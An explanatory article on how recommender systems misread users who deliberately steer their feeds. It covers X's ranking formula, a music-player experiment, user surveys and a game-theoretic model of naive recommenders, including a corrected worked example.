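# Recommender systems that ignore strategic users: the harms and the remedies

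## Why behaviour on a platform may not show what people like

A recommender system is software that picks which of a platform's many videos, posts, songs or products each user sees next. TikTok, Netflix, Spotify and Amazon all depend on one. No company can ask each user about every item, so the software infers people's tastes mostly from their behaviour, such as what they click, how long they watch, what they "like" and what they skip. Economists call tastes inferred this way revealed preferences. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) notes that systems using stated preferences, such as ratings of individual items, have largely gone out of use because they predicted behaviour less well.

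Many users know that their clicks and skips affect what a platform recommends, and some choose what to click or skip with future recommendations in mind. A system that treats this behaviour as plain evidence of taste can misjudge what its users like, and so can a company that uses the same records to plan changes to its system.

### From clicks to an estimate of taste

X, formerly Twitter, has published much of its code, and *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traces how the 2025 version builds the "For You" feed. The software gathers about 1,700 posts, partly from accounts the user follows and partly from accounts suggested by the user's interests. It scores each post by predicting how the user will react to it. Before and after scoring, it drops posts that are too old, already seen or flagged as unsafe, and then it mixes the remaining posts with advertisements.

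Scoring is the step that turns past behaviour into something like a taste. X's 2026 model, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site, predicts 15 kinds of reaction to each post, among them a like, a reply, a click, time spent on the post and a tap on "not interested". Each prediction is a probability. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, give the formula that combines them:

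S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ

Here each p is the predicted probability of one reaction, and each w is the weight the company gives it. Social Media Today reported that in August 2026 a like had a weight of 0.5, a reply about 5 and "not interested" −43. Leaving other reactions aside, a post with a 20% chance of a like, a 2% chance of a reply and a 0.1% chance of "not interested" would score 0.1 + 0.1 − 0.043 = 0.157. If the chance of "not interested" rose to 0.5%, the score would drop to −0.015.

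The probabilities come from other people's histories as well as the user's own. As *Recommended Selves* (2026) explains, the inference is roughly that if people with some property have engaged with a kind of post, another person with that property probably will too. A click therefore records an opinion of one video and also makes the user look more like some groups of users and less like others. Clicks on *mainstream content*, meaning content that most users of every group like, do little to show which group a user belongs to. For example, opera lovers and football fans may both enjoy cat videos.

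A recommender system has no history for a new user, so in an early period called the *cold start* it shows varied content to learn the user's tastes. If it showed someone only football clips, it would have no record of how that person responds to cooking. A field experiment in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) suggests that a system can also learn this way about established users. Sleep reminders meant to curb late-night use also led people to react to content that the recommender had served less often before. The share of celebrity content in their recommendations then rose, most clearly among users with a moderate amount of earlier exposure, with relative increases of 1.13% and 1.71% in two such groups. These effects are small, and the researchers infer the learning from the pattern of later feeds, but the pattern is what one would expect if the system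 had learned from a burst of unfamiliar content.

### The usual assumption, and the users who break it

Designers usually infer users' tastes from their behaviour by assuming that a reaction depends on the user and the item, and not on the algorithm that chose the item. This assumption is called exogeneity. Cen, Ilyas and Mądry (2023), in *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms*, give the example of a skipped YouTube video. Under exogeneity, the user would have skipped the video whichever algorithm had recommended it, so YouTube can attribute the skip to the video and recommend accordingly. The assumption is convenient because data gathered under one algorithm could then be used to evaluate any other. It would also be reasonable if people thought only about the item on the screen.

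*Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024) presents a model that distinguishes strategic users from non-strategic ones. At each step t, from 1 to T, the system recommends an item Zₜ, the user responds with a behaviour Bₜ (such as watching for five seconds and pressing "like"), and the user gets a payoff U(Zₜ, Bₜ), a number for how good that moment was.

A *myopic user* responds only to the item on the screen. At every step this user chooses the behaviour Bₜ that makes

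U(Zₜ, Bₜ)

as large as possible. A *strategic user* chooses behaviour partly for its effect on later recommendations. This user settles on a policy, a way of responding to whatever comes up, that makes the expected value of

U(Z₁, B₁) + U(Z₂, B₂) + … + U(Z_T, B_T)

as large as possible. What separates the two is that the later items in the sum depend on the earlier behaviour, by way of the algorithm as the user pictures it. That picture may be quite wrong; the definition only requires that the user act on it. When T = 1 there is no later feed to influence, and the two kinds of user behave alike.

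The model also shows why buttons are easy to use strategically. Fifty seconds of a good song may be just as pleasant whether the listener then presses "like" or "dislike". A myopic listener therefore has no reason to prefer either button, but a strategic listener can choose the one that leads to better recommendations without enjoying the current song any less. Surveys and a laboratory experiment indicate that a large share of users steer their recommendations.

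### A cat video worth skipping

Cen and colleagues describe a user who would enjoy a cat video but skips it for fear of seeing only cat videos afterwards. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a cat video is worth 3 points to this user, a skipped video is worth 0, and a video in a varied feed is worth 4 on average. The visit lasts ten videos. The user believes that watching the cat video, which comes first, will make the other nine cat videos too, and that skipping it will keep the feed varied.

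- Watch: 3 + 9 × 3 = 30 points.
- Skip: 0 + 9 × 4 = 36 points.

A myopic user compares 3 with 0 and watches. A strategic user compares 30 with 36 and skips.

Whether skipping is worthwhile depends on how far ahead the user looks. Skipping loses 3 points now and gains 1 point on each later video, so the user comes out ahead only if more than three videos are still to come. It also depends on how likely the user thinks it is that the feed will fill with cat videos. If they put that chance at p, skipping gains 9p points on average, which exceeds the 3-point loss only when p is above one third. Two people with identical tastes can therefore behave in opposite ways because one of them is about to get off the bus, or has heard a different theory of how the feed works. Cen and colleagues point out that such theories also affect what form the behaviour takes. Someone who believes that viewing time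 counts will cut the video short, while someone who believes that only likes and comments count may watch to the end and press nothing.

A user's *consumption plan* is the probability that the user consumes each type of content when shown it. *Distortion* is the gap between what a user consumes and what the user would consume if it didn't affect later recommendations. Skipping the cat video is a downward distortion. Distortion can also be upward, as when someone "hearts" a dull video in the hope of seeing more from its creator.

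When users don't act strategically, their behaviour is a good guide to what they like. In *Recommending to Strategic Users*, Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata (2023) give a user 1 point for consuming an item the user likes, −1 for consuming one the user dislikes and 0 for passing. Suppose someone likes 75% of cooking videos. Watching all of those and no others earns an average of 0.75 points per video shown. Watching everything earns 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, and watching only two thirds of the good ones also earns 0.5. Myopic users, who ignore how their choices affect later recommendations, therefore do best by consuming exactly what they like, so a system could infer their tastes from how much they consume.

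### Committing first

Haupt and colleagues model users and the recommender, meaning the company and its software, as players in a game. The recommender first commits to a rule that turns consumption during the cold start into later recommendations. Users, who know the rule, then choose what to consume during the cold start. Finally, the recommender makes the recommendations that the rule prescribes. Economists call a game in which one side commits first and the other responds a Stackelberg game.

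An *equilibrium* is a state in which users and recommender each do what they judge best, given what the other does. Two kinds matter here, and they differ in what the recommender assumes about its users. A *naive recommender* assumes that all users are myopic and that their behaviour shows what they like. It adopts the rule that would suit such users, and the real users respond to that rule strategically. An *adapting recommender* chooses its rule in anticipation of how strategic users will respond. When a user skips the cat video, a naive recommender records the user as indifferent to cats. An adapting recommender allows for cat lovers who skip, and might limit how much a single viewing changes the feed so that cat lovers no longer need to skip.

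This kind of naivety can last. Under Haupt and colleagues' definition, the tastes that a naive recommender infers must exactly fit the consumption it observes. Some imaginary population of myopic users would have produced the same counts, so the recommender can't detect its mistake from them. An adapting recommender avoids this mistake only by knowing how tastes are really distributed, which is hard to learn when most of the available records come from people who may have been strategic.

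Both equilibria rest on the strong idealisation that users know the rule. X has published its code, but Bekavac and Mayer found 13 places where the running system depends on models, lists or settings that the release leaves out. The rule also changes. Li and Gao note that the weight of a reply was 13.5 in the 2023 code and 5.0 in the August 2026 figures. Real users therefore have to guess. Cen and colleagues, whose 2023 model also assumes that users know the rule, expect wrong guesses to make the effects worse, though they leave the case for later work. Guesswork also limits what a company can achieve by announcing a better rule. A strategic user has grounds to behave differently only if the company makes a *credible commitment*, a promise about the use of data that users have reason to believe will be kept.

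### Impulse and changing tastes

Behaviour can be a misleading guide to what people like even when they aren't acting strategically. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, give the example of a party guest who empties a bowl of potato chips almost without noticing. The host concludes that the guest loves chips and refills the bowl, while the guest hopes someone will take it away. In their model, each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. If an item appeals to the impulsive self, the user automatically moves on to the next item. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to leave. A long session may therefore mean that the user is happy, or that the reflective self seldom got to decide.

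Someone who overeats from a bowl of chips is not trying to signal anything, and would have overeaten even if nobody were tending the bowl. Impulsive behaviour like this can satisfy the usual assumption, that behaviour depends on the item and not on the algorithm, and still be a poor guide to what the person wants. Strategic behaviour violates the assumption because it depends on the algorithm too.

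A user's behaviour can mix considered choice with impulse. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models a user whose reflective self decides whether to engage and whose impulsive self decides for how long. For example, a listener may want calm music while working but also be a fan of a distracting singer. Suppose the singer keeps the listener on autoplay for ten songs and calm music for four. An algorithm that maximises listening time will offer the singer unless the listener accepts less than 40% of such offers, because at 40% the singer averages four songs per offer, the same as calm music. Each refusal gives up some enjoyment now, so refusing is worthwhile only for listeners who look far enough ahead. Users in this model commit first, the reverse of the order in Haupt and colleagues' game. They do so through habits that the algorithm learns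 from abundant data, which leaves the work of correcting the feed to them.

The feed may also change people's tastes. Someone who watches cat videos for a month may come to love them, and their clicks then accurately reflect a taste that the recommender helped create. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) describes how researchers have modelled such change, both with theories of how opinions spread between people and by learning it from data. It is difficult to separate the recommender's effect from changes that would have happened anyway. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) proposes comparing users' preferences with an estimate of how those preferences would have evolved without the recommender, and notes that ordinary engagement measures don't count such shifts as either good or bad.

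A thought experiment distinguishes the three cases. Suppose each user is credibly told that nothing they watch today will affect tomorrow's feed. The strategic cat lover now watches the cat video. The impulsive viewer and the viewer whose taste has changed both behave as before, but only the impulsive viewer regrets it.

### Harm without a conflict of interest

Haupt and colleagues and Kleinberg and colleagues both assume a platform whose only goal is its users' own good, and both find that it still serves them badly because it misinterprets what they do. Companies do want attention while users want something better, but neither finding depends on that conflict.

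In the cat video example, suppose the company cares only about the user's total over the ten videos. The best outcome for both sides is that the user watches the cat video and the feed stays varied, for 3 + 36 = 39 points. A myopic user facing the rule described above gets 30. A strategic user skips the cat video and gets 36, which is better for both the user and the company. In their 2023 model, Cen and colleagues likewise find that strategic users can raise a platform's payoff when its algorithm stays fixed and the two sides' interests are close enough. But both sides still lose the 3 points from the cat video, and the company's record now wrongly suggests that the user does not like cat videos.

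## Evidence that users try to shape their recommendations

A platform's own records can hardly show whether people steer their feeds, because a skip looks the same whether the user disliked the video or feared being shown many similar ones. To tell these apart, a researcher has to change what people believe about the algorithm while keeping what they see the same. Cen and colleagues did this with a purpose-built music player, in what was to their knowledge the first experimental test for strategic users of recommender systems. Surveys and interviews give some idea of how common the behaviour is on real platforms and what people hope to get from it.

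### An experiment with random songs

Strategic listeners, unlike myopic ones, should behave differently depending on which of their actions they think the algorithm uses and whether they expect later recommendations. Cen and colleagues therefore varied both beliefs.

Their music player had roughly the same controls as Spotify. Participants could like, dislike, skip or restart a song, or jump to another point in it, during two five-minute listening sessions. The player drew songs at random from 196 that the researchers had bought from the top-song lists of 16 genres, so nothing a participant did affected which song came next. If the player had personalised the music, people who pressed "like" more often would soon have heard different songs, and those songs could have caused any difference in their behaviour.

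The researchers first divided participants at random into two halves. One half read that the study was testing a music discovery algorithm, which would learn their tastes and recommend songs for them to judge at the end. The other half read that the study aimed to learn what music the general population likes, with no mention of recommendations. Everyone then had a warm-up session, with instructions to behave as they would on Spotify or Pandora. Before the second session, the researchers randomly divided participants again, this time into three groups. One group read that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, another read that it would give more weight to listening time, and the third received the warm-up instructions again. Together, the two divisions produced six groups.

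The researchers recruited 750 people online. They excluded 28 for technical trouble, 50 for failing attention checks and 15 for extreme behaviour, which left 657. About 70% of these used music recommenders at least a few times a week. The researchers had preregistered their hypotheses and main analyses.

In the second session, participants who had read that likes and dislikes affected recommendations used those buttons on 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for those who had read that listening time did. Participants who received no new information fell between the two, about three songs from each. The notice about listening time did not mention likes, so its readers apparently already believed that likes matter and used the buttons less once they had reason to think otherwise.

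The promise of personal recommendations also had a large effect. It led people to like or dislike 3.6 more songs, an increase of nearly half, and to skip 3.0 more songs within the first five seconds ("fast skips"). The table gives the differences for all five measures.

| Measure | Notice that likes count | Notice that listening time counts | Promise of recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes and dislikes | +2.9 | −3.0 | +3.6 |
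| Fast skips | no clear difference | no clear difference | +3.0 |
| Clicks on other controls, such as pause | no clear difference | no clear difference | +6.9 |
| Average listening time per song | no clear difference | no clear difference | shorter |
| Variation in listening time between songs | lower, but not significantly | higher, but not significantly | lower |

The two notice columns compare each group with participants who received no new information. The last column compares people who expected recommendations with people who did not.

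### Listening time and a missing interaction

The results on listening time are much weaker than those on buttons. Someone who believes listening time counts might stay longer with songs they want more of and leave the others sooner. Their average listening time could then stay the same while the variation between songs grew. Variation grew in the group that read about listening time and shrank in the group that read about likes, but neither change was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing many outcomes.

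By contrast, people who expected recommendations spent roughly a fifth to a quarter less time on each song, and their listening time varied less. Cen and colleagues think these participants were sifting through songs quickly to give the algorithm more feedback, which left less time for music they enjoyed. If so, they gave up some enjoyment now for a later benefit, as the theory predicts. The study did not measure enjoyment, however, so the size of the sacrifice is unknown.

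Another result fits the theory less well. If people respond to news about the algorithm in order to get better recommendations, the news should matter most to those who expect recommendations. The researchers found no strong evidence, on any measure, that the effect of the notices depended on whether participants had been promised recommendations. Participants who expected none changed their use of the like button in about the same proportion as the others.

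Cen and colleagues suggest that people who want good recommendations press "like" more whatever the notice says, because they have learned from experience that likes count most. They also acknowledge that participants who were not promised recommendations may have carried over habits from real platforms. A simpler possibility is that these participants were trying to help the researchers, not shape a future feed. The researchers had told them that they wanted to learn what the public likes, and had told some of them which signals they would use to learn it. The estimate is also imprecise. Given its standard error, the notice about likes could have been anywhere from about a third less effective to about 40% more effective among people who expected recommendations than among those who did not.

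The promise is therefore better evidence of strategic behaviour than the notices, because it changed only whether people had later recommendations to influence. The notices are still evidence against the usual assumption that a reaction depends only on the user and the item. Whatever their motive, people heard the same random mix of songs and reacted differently because of what they believed about the algorithm.

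### Could participants have been trying to please?

People in experiments sometimes do what they think the researcher hopes to see, a problem known as experimenter demand. This is a concern here because participants could take a notice that likes count as a hint to press "like". Cen and colleagues give three arguments that experimenter demand is not the main explanation.

The promise of recommendations changed all five measures, even though it contained no hint about which actions mattered and no participant saw both versions of the study's purpose. This seems a good argument that participants were trying to shape their recommendations, though perhaps not a complete one. The promise came with a description of the study as a test of an algorithm, and some people may try harder when they think they are testing something.

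The researchers also point out that people changed behaviour the instructions never mentioned. Most clearly, those who read about listening time gave fewer likes. A participant trying to oblige the researchers might also have inferred that likes now counted for less, but that takes more than following a hint. Their other example, the change in listening-time variation among those who read about likes, was not statistically significant.

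Their last argument is that younger and older people responded differently, which they consider unlikely under experimenter demand. This is the weakest of the three, because people of different ages might also differ in how they try to please an experimenter. Together, the arguments make it hard to believe that demand produced the whole effect of the promise, but they leave more doubt about the notices.

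### Differences between people

The researchers expected younger people to be more strategic. They planned to look at participants under 25, but only 72 people were that young, so they split the sample at 35 instead. When promised recommendations, the younger group made 5.6 more fast skips and the older group made 1.3 more. The increase in likes and dislikes was larger in the older group (4.4, compared with 2.7 in the younger group), though this difference could easily be chance. Older participants therefore seem to steer their recommendations too, perhaps by different means.

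Frequent users of music services responded more strongly to the promise than occasional users. They liked or disliked 4.7 more songs, compared with 1.5 more among occasional users. Their fast skips and other clicks also increased more, though these differences were not significant at the usual level. This pattern fits the idea that people steer more when they have more to gain. But there were only 200 occasional users, and the comparison replaced a planned one between TikTok users and others, which the researchers had to drop because they mistakenly left the TikTok question out of the final survey.

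All these figures are averages, and the experiment cannot show how many individuals were strategic. A later analysis of the full distribution of behaviour suggests that some people did not react at all. About 15% of those who expected recommendations liked or disliked at most one song, compared with 14% of the others. The difference appeared among more active people. Of those who expected recommendations, 41% liked or disliked at most five songs, compared with 52% of the others.

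The experiment also did not measure harm. A listener who presses "like" on a song they love, hoping to get more like it, is acting strategically but also truthfully. More likes may even have given the researchers a better picture of people's tastes. But comments after the sessions show that likes were not always truthful. One participant hated a Blink-182 song but gave it a thumbs-up because they loved the band and punk in general. A recommender that took this at face value would have wrongly recorded that the participant liked the song.

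### How many people say they steer

Researchers have mostly studied behaviour outside the laboratory by asking users about it. After the music sessions, Cen and colleagues asked participants whether they ever "talk" to their algorithm or "hide" things from it. About 47% clearly described steering their recommendations, 28% described no steering, and the remaining answers were unclear. The researchers had ChatGPT sort the answers in ten separate sessions, and the 47% figure is rough, with a reported standard deviation of 19 percentage points. The question also gave examples, such as giving a song a thumbs-up just to see similar songs, which may have prompted some people to agree.

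In the winter of 2022–23, Haupt and colleagues surveyed 100 TikTok users in the United States. Around 60% said they did something to curate their feed. 21% made sure to watch the kind of content they wanted more of, and 17% gave explicit feedback such as likes and follows. Some people watched things they did not like to avoid signaling to TikTok that they disliked the whole category.

In *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2026) report a May 2025 survey of 100 American users of social media, streaming and music services. Of these, 92 believed that their behaviour affects what they see later, 68 said they had interacted with an item to get more like it, and 62 said they had avoided an item to get less like it.

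*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), a collection of studies that compare people with AI imitations of them, includes a larger survey of 591 people, with separate questions about TikTok and Netflix. Slightly over half of each service's users reported giving a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to see more or less of something. When asked how they react to content they don't want to see again, 51% of TikTok users said they scroll past it faster than they otherwise would or change how they treat other content, compared with 31% of Netflix users.

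| Survey | People | Behaviour | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cen and colleagues | participants in the music study | any definite steering, in their own words | about 47% |
| Haupt and colleagues | 100 TikTok users | doing anything to curate the feed | about 60% |
| Fedorova and colleagues | 100 users of various services | ever engaging with an item to see more like it | 68% |
| Fedorova and colleagues | the same 100 | ever avoiding an item to see less like it | 62% |
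| *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* | 234 TikTok users | rating items to steer recommendations | 53% |
| *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* | the same 234 | scrolling faster or changing other behaviour | 51% |
| *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* | 392 Netflix users | rating items to steer recommendations | 54% |
| *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* | the same 392 | scrolling faster or changing other behaviour | 31% |

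Much of the spread probably comes from how the questions were worded. The 68% includes anyone who has even once liked a cooking video to get more recipes. The questions about ratings also count people who use a feedback button for its obvious purpose, which need not mislead anyone. The question about scrolling comes closest to measuring distortion in the sense used here, because people had to compare what they do with what they would otherwise have done.

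The samples share a weakness. All four research groups recruited through websites that pay people to take part in studies or do small tasks. These people spend a lot of time online and may think about algorithms more than most. The TikTok sample was also mostly between 30 and 59, older than the typical TikTok user.

People can also steer their recommendations without reporting it. In the music study, people who said they had not changed their behaviour between sessions still liked or disliked 2.1 more songs after reading that likes counted, and 3.4 fewer after reading that listening time counted. Cen and colleagues take this as a sign that some steering is unconscious, which is plausible because a habit formed over years on Spotify would not feel like a strategy.

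Simulated respondents don't solve these problems. The AI imitations in *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* greatly overstated how strategic people are. 99.5% of the imitations of Netflix users said that they rated items to steer recommendations, compared with 54% of the people themselves. An imitation's answer was also almost no help in predicting the answer of the person it imitated.

### What people would watch in private

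Haupt and colleagues asked the TikTok users in their study whether they would behave differently if the app had a private mode that recorded nothing. What users chose to watch in such a mode would show what they had been avoiding while the app recorded them.

Just under 30% said they would watch a wider range of content. The researchers sorted their reasons into three groups. Ten people would watch things they currently avoid, such as embarrassing or risky videos. Nine would watch things they like but don't want to "clog" their feed with. Another nine would explore kinds of content they had not seen before. Haupt and colleagues connect the last two groups, 18 people in all, with strategic behaviour. People who avoid embarrassing videos may be concerned about their reputation or privacy, and might avoid them even if the feed never changed.

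Most of the others expected their viewing to stay the same. Forty-five gave no particular reason, but 14 said that a private mode would make their recommendations less personal. These 14 were also thinking about future recommendations, since they wanted the app to keep learning from them. Counting only those who would change their viewing leaves them out.

The question was hypothetical, and people are not always good at predicting what they would do. But some already create their own private modes. Participants in the music study described searching in a browser's incognito window or keeping a separate YouTube account for links from friends. One was afraid to let a friend with different musical tastes search on their phone. When people move part of their viewing elsewhere, the main account's history is missing things they wanted to see.

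### Theories about which behaviour counts

Researchers use the term "folk theories" for users' informal explanations of how a recommender works. Haupt and colleagues tested one part of these theories by giving the TikTok users in their study a goal and asking which of several videos they would watch to reach it.

To get more sport videos, most people chose a video about beard-cutting in one scenario and one about weight loss in another, over options such as a song in a historic venue or dog training. To get less make-up content, most chose American football in one scenario and weightlifting in another. More than half explained their choices by whether men or women traditionally watch such content. About 20% cited other stereotypes, and only about 10% cited similarity between the videos.

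Trimming a beard has little in common with playing football, but the choice makes sense if the user thinks TikTok groups videos by who watches them, as recommenders that learn from other people's histories broadly do. A strategic user may therefore watch a video for what it suggests about them rather than for its subject. The test cannot show how often users do this, because the researchers supplied the goal.

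For *Beyond Explicit and Implicit*, Li, Kuo and colleagues (2025) interviewed 34 users of Chinese platforms, mainly Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, and Xiaohongshu, an app for sharing pictures and videos. Most were between 18 and 25. They often used ordinary actions as deliberate signals to the algorithm, which the researchers call intentional implicit feedback. Twenty people ignored or swiped past posts for this purpose, 19 ran searches, 14 clicked on posts and 12 stopped using an app or switched to another. The most popular feedback button was "not interested", which 21 people used. One interviewee talked loudly about certain topics, hoping the phone would overhear.

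Only two of the 34 described pressing "like" as a way to steer, and most treated it as a sign of appreciation. In the music experiment, however, the main change people made when they wanted good recommendations was to press "like" more often. The two studies differ in country, medium and method, so the contrast can't be attributed to any one of these, but a company could not assume that a like is strategic on one app because it is on another.

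People also chose different methods for different purposes. In their interviews, Li and colleagues counted 29 cases in which someone acted to make their feed more varied, and 24 of these involved ordinary actions such as searching for a new topic. People used buttons in 10 of the 12 cases in which they wanted to get rid of inappropriate content. Several found the "not interested" button too strong for content that merely bored them. One interviewee preferred to swipe past because they worried that the button might keep a post from people who needed it.

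Deliberate signals could also have unwanted effects. One person watched a long video to the end and then had to mark related posts "not interested" several times to undo the effect. Another had searched repeatedly for the anime series *Haikyuu!!*, which still filled their feed after they had moved on to a different series. A third, with an established interest in badminton and a new one in snowboarding, spent more time on snowboarding videos to get more of them. Someone comparing the viewing times might underestimate how much this person likes badminton.

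The interviews are good evidence that some users behave this way and of their reasons for doing so, but not of how common the behaviour is. Li and colleagues sought out active users, asked some of them to refer others, and asked directly about strategies for managing what they saw.

### Acting on other people's feeds

Some users try to influence what other people see. In the survey by Fedorova and colleagues, 57 of the 100 respondents believed that their behaviour affects other people's recommendations, and 32 had acted on this idea. Twenty had engaged with something to help it spread, 20 had avoided something to stop it from spreading, and some had done both.

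Of those who had tried to help something spread, 16 wanted to promote creators or sources they liked or supported, and six mentioned charity. One person liked, shared, saved and commented on a video by a woman raising money for a personal cause. Those who held back from engaging had more varied reasons. Eight wanted to limit content they thought harmful, such as a sensational news story, and seven had political motives.

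A strategic user, as defined earlier, acts to improve their own later recommendations, so these people may be strategic only in a looser sense. But their behaviour misleads a recommender in the same way. The person who left the news story alone may have found it fascinating, and the one who boosted the fundraising video may not want a feed full of similar appeals. The survey is in an appendix to a theoretical paper on when such boosting helps neglected groups, and Fedorova and colleagues describe its numbers as preliminary.

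### Evidence from live platforms

The sleep-reminder experiment in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* indicates, on a real platform and at scale, that users' behaviour affects their feeds, so their folk theories about feeds can have practical consequences. Contrary to its purpose, the campaign made the platform more engaging, and the effect lasted after the reminders ended. The researchers attribute this to the recommender's learning, not to novelty or persuasion alone.

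The experiment supports strategic users' belief that unusual behaviour today can change their recommendations for some time afterwards. It is not evidence of strategic behaviour, because as far as anyone knows, the users in it were not trying to change their feeds.

Testing for strategic users on a live platform is harder than with a music player. Once people start to steer their recommendations, their feeds change, which changes their behaviour in turn. People also form their theories of the algorithm gradually from what they see, whereas participants in the music study read how it worked. Cen and colleagues hypothesise that steering is even more common on services such as TikTok, where users are more aware of the algorithm. They leave open whether steering makes users better off.

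## How a naive recommender misjudges its users

The surveys and the music experiment show that many people steer their recommendations, but not whether this improves their feeds. Haupt and colleagues address that question with the game-theoretic model behind their TikTok survey. In the model, the recommender's only goal is to serve its users' interests and every user chooses sensibly, yet everyone can end up worse off than necessary. But the paper's main example contains errors, and one of its theorems does not hold in general. The corrected figures in this section come from a recalculation, not from the paper.

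### From consumption plans to recommendations

As described earlier, the game has three phases in which the recommender commits to a rule, users go through the cold start, and the recommender applies the rule. Each user likes an item of content type j with probability θⱼ, which is their taste for that type. They also choose a consumption plan, which sets the probability aⱼ that they consume an item of each type. The recommender sees only how many items of each type the user consumed. In Haupt and colleagues' illustration, a user plans to consume 30% of American football clips, 50% of dog videos and 10% of videos about the Kardashians. They consume 10, 50 and 3 of them, respectively, and the recommender responds with more animal videos.

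The counts vary by chance, following a Poisson distribution, the standard formula for how often an unlikely event happens over many opportunities. If type j makes up a share pⱼ of the cold start, the average count is pⱼaⱼ and the probability of a count of zero is e^(−pⱼaⱼ), where e is about 2.718. Even a user who consumes everything averages only one item over the whole cold start, so many users leave an empty record. Two people with the same plan can also leave different records, which is how the recommender confuses one group with another.

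As before, a liked item is worth 1 point, a disliked one −1 and a skipped one 0. Someone who plans to consume no more of a type than they like can stick to items they like, and earns aⱼ points per item shown. Someone who plans to consume more must include items they dislike, and earns θⱼ − (aⱼ − θⱼ) = 2θⱼ − aⱼ. One formula covers both cases:

cold-start payoff = sum over all types of pⱼ × (2 min(θⱼ, aⱼ) − aⱼ)

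After the cold start, the user receives a single type of content, x, and gets

future payoff = w × θₓ

The future weight w equals δ/(1 − δ), where δ is between 0 and 1 and measures how much users care about later items. If δ is two thirds, w is 2. The recommender's payoff is the same as the user's in both phases.

In a naive equilibrium, the recommender uses the rule that would be best if its users were myopic, and the real users respond with the plans that are best for them across both phases. Myopic users consume exactly what they like, so the recommender assumes that whatever the real users consume reflects their tastes, even when they chose it strategically.

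Each user takes the rule as fixed, because one person's record is too small a part of the data to change it.

### When distortion begins

Haupt and colleagues prove in their Theorem 3.2 that, once users care enough about the future, at least some of them consume more or less than they like in any naive equilibrium. The theorem has three conditions. The recommender must serve at least two types of content, depending on the record. No user may be exactly indifferent between the types it serves. Every taste must lie strictly between 0 and 1, so that users can consume either more or less than they like.

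The proof compares a fixed loss with a benefit that grows with w. If users were truthful, the best rule would depend on their tastes but not on w, since w multiplies the value of every recommendation equally. Under that rule, consuming some type of content makes a user less likely to receive their favourite. A user who avoids that type gives up at most θⱼ points in the cold start, but improves later recommendations by some fixed amount C, which is worth wC points. The user therefore gains by avoiding it when wC is greater than θⱼ, or equivalently when δ is greater than θⱼ/(C + θⱼ). If θⱼ is 0.9 and C is 0.1, w would have to be above 9.

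Shirali finds a similar threshold in the game described earlier, in which users commit first and the algorithm maximises engagement. Suppose the algorithm will keep offering a tempting item unless the user refuses it. The user refuses only if they look more than r/(r − t) items ahead, where r is the value of the item they really want and t is the value of the tempting one. If r is 5 and t is 4, the user has to look more than five items ahead. If r is 5 and t is 1, looking two items ahead is enough. The two models differ in who moves first and what the platform wants, but both link selective refusal to foresight, which is somewhat reassuring.

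Theorem 3.2 does not imply that every user distorts their consumption, or that distortion does much harm. Showing either would require analyzing a particular population.

### Two groups with a taste in common

Imagine a platform with football (majority content), cat videos (mainstream content) and opera (minority content). Each makes up a third of the cold start. The future weight is 2, and 45% of users belong to the minority. The groups like the following shares of each type:

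| | Majority content | Mainstream content | Minority content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority members | 100% | 90% | 0% |
| Minority members | 0% | 90% | 90% |

Their tastes, in the order of the table, are (1, 0.9, 0) and (0, 0.9, 0.9). Everyone likes most of the mainstream content, so a recommender that knew these tastes would rarely make a mistake by serving it.

There is nevertheless a naive equilibrium in which nobody receives mainstream content after the cold start. Minority members avoid it and follow the plan (0, 0, 0.9). Majority members watch all mainstream content, including the tenth they dislike, and follow the plan (1, 1, 0). The recommender serves majority content to users who watched majority or mainstream content but no minority content, and minority content to everyone else, including users with empty records.

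Minority members avoid mainstream content because consuming it can lead the recommender to misclassify them as majority members. Watching the mainstream items they like adds 0.3 points to their cold start. But there is a 19% chance that they consume at least one mainstream item (26%) and no minority content (74%), and the recommender then serves them content they never like. The right recommendation is worth 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 points, so the expected loss is about 0.35. The truthful plan gives 2.05 points in total, while avoiding mainstream content removes this risk and gives 0.3 + 1.8 = 2.10.

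Majority members, by contrast, watch a little more mainstream content than they like during the cold start, because the recommender will serve them minority content if they consume nothing. This raises their payoff only from 1.572 to 1.573, and 51% of them still leave an empty record and get minority content.

The recommender's estimates also support keeping its rule. When it treats users' plans as their tastes, it estimates that mainstream content appeals only to the majority. Minority members with empty records make up 0.45 × e^(−0.3) = 33% of all users, and majority members with empty records make up 0.55 × e^(−2/3) = 28%. Multiplying these shares by how much each group seems to like its own content (0.9 and 1) gives 0.30 for minority content and 0.28 for mainstream content, so minority content looks like the better choice for a user with an empty record.

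A second naive equilibrium, in which everybody is truthful, is much better. The recommender serves majority content to anyone who watched some of it, and mainstream content to everyone else. It could also serve minority content to users who watched some of that, since they like it as much as mainstream content. Minority members always receive content of which they like 90%, so they can't gain by distorting what they watch, and neither can majority members. Theorem 3.2 does not exclude this equilibrium, because some tastes are exactly 0 or 1 and the minority likes two of the content types equally.

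| Points per user | Minority | Majority | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad equilibrium | 2.10 | 1.57 | 1.81 |
| Truthful equilibrium | 2.40 | 2.49 | 2.45 |

### What differs from the published example

Haupt and colleagues use the same tastes, exposure, future weight and rule, but their formula for the minority's size gives 57%, which would make it the majority. The formula seems to have a misplaced minus sign, and correcting it gives about 43%.

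The plans are (1, 0.9, 0) for the majority and (0, 0, 1) for the minority, and neither is a best response to the rule. A minority member who avoids majority and mainstream content is already certain to receive minority content, so they lose a little and gain nothing by watching minority items they dislike. Majority members do gain slightly by distorting what they watch.

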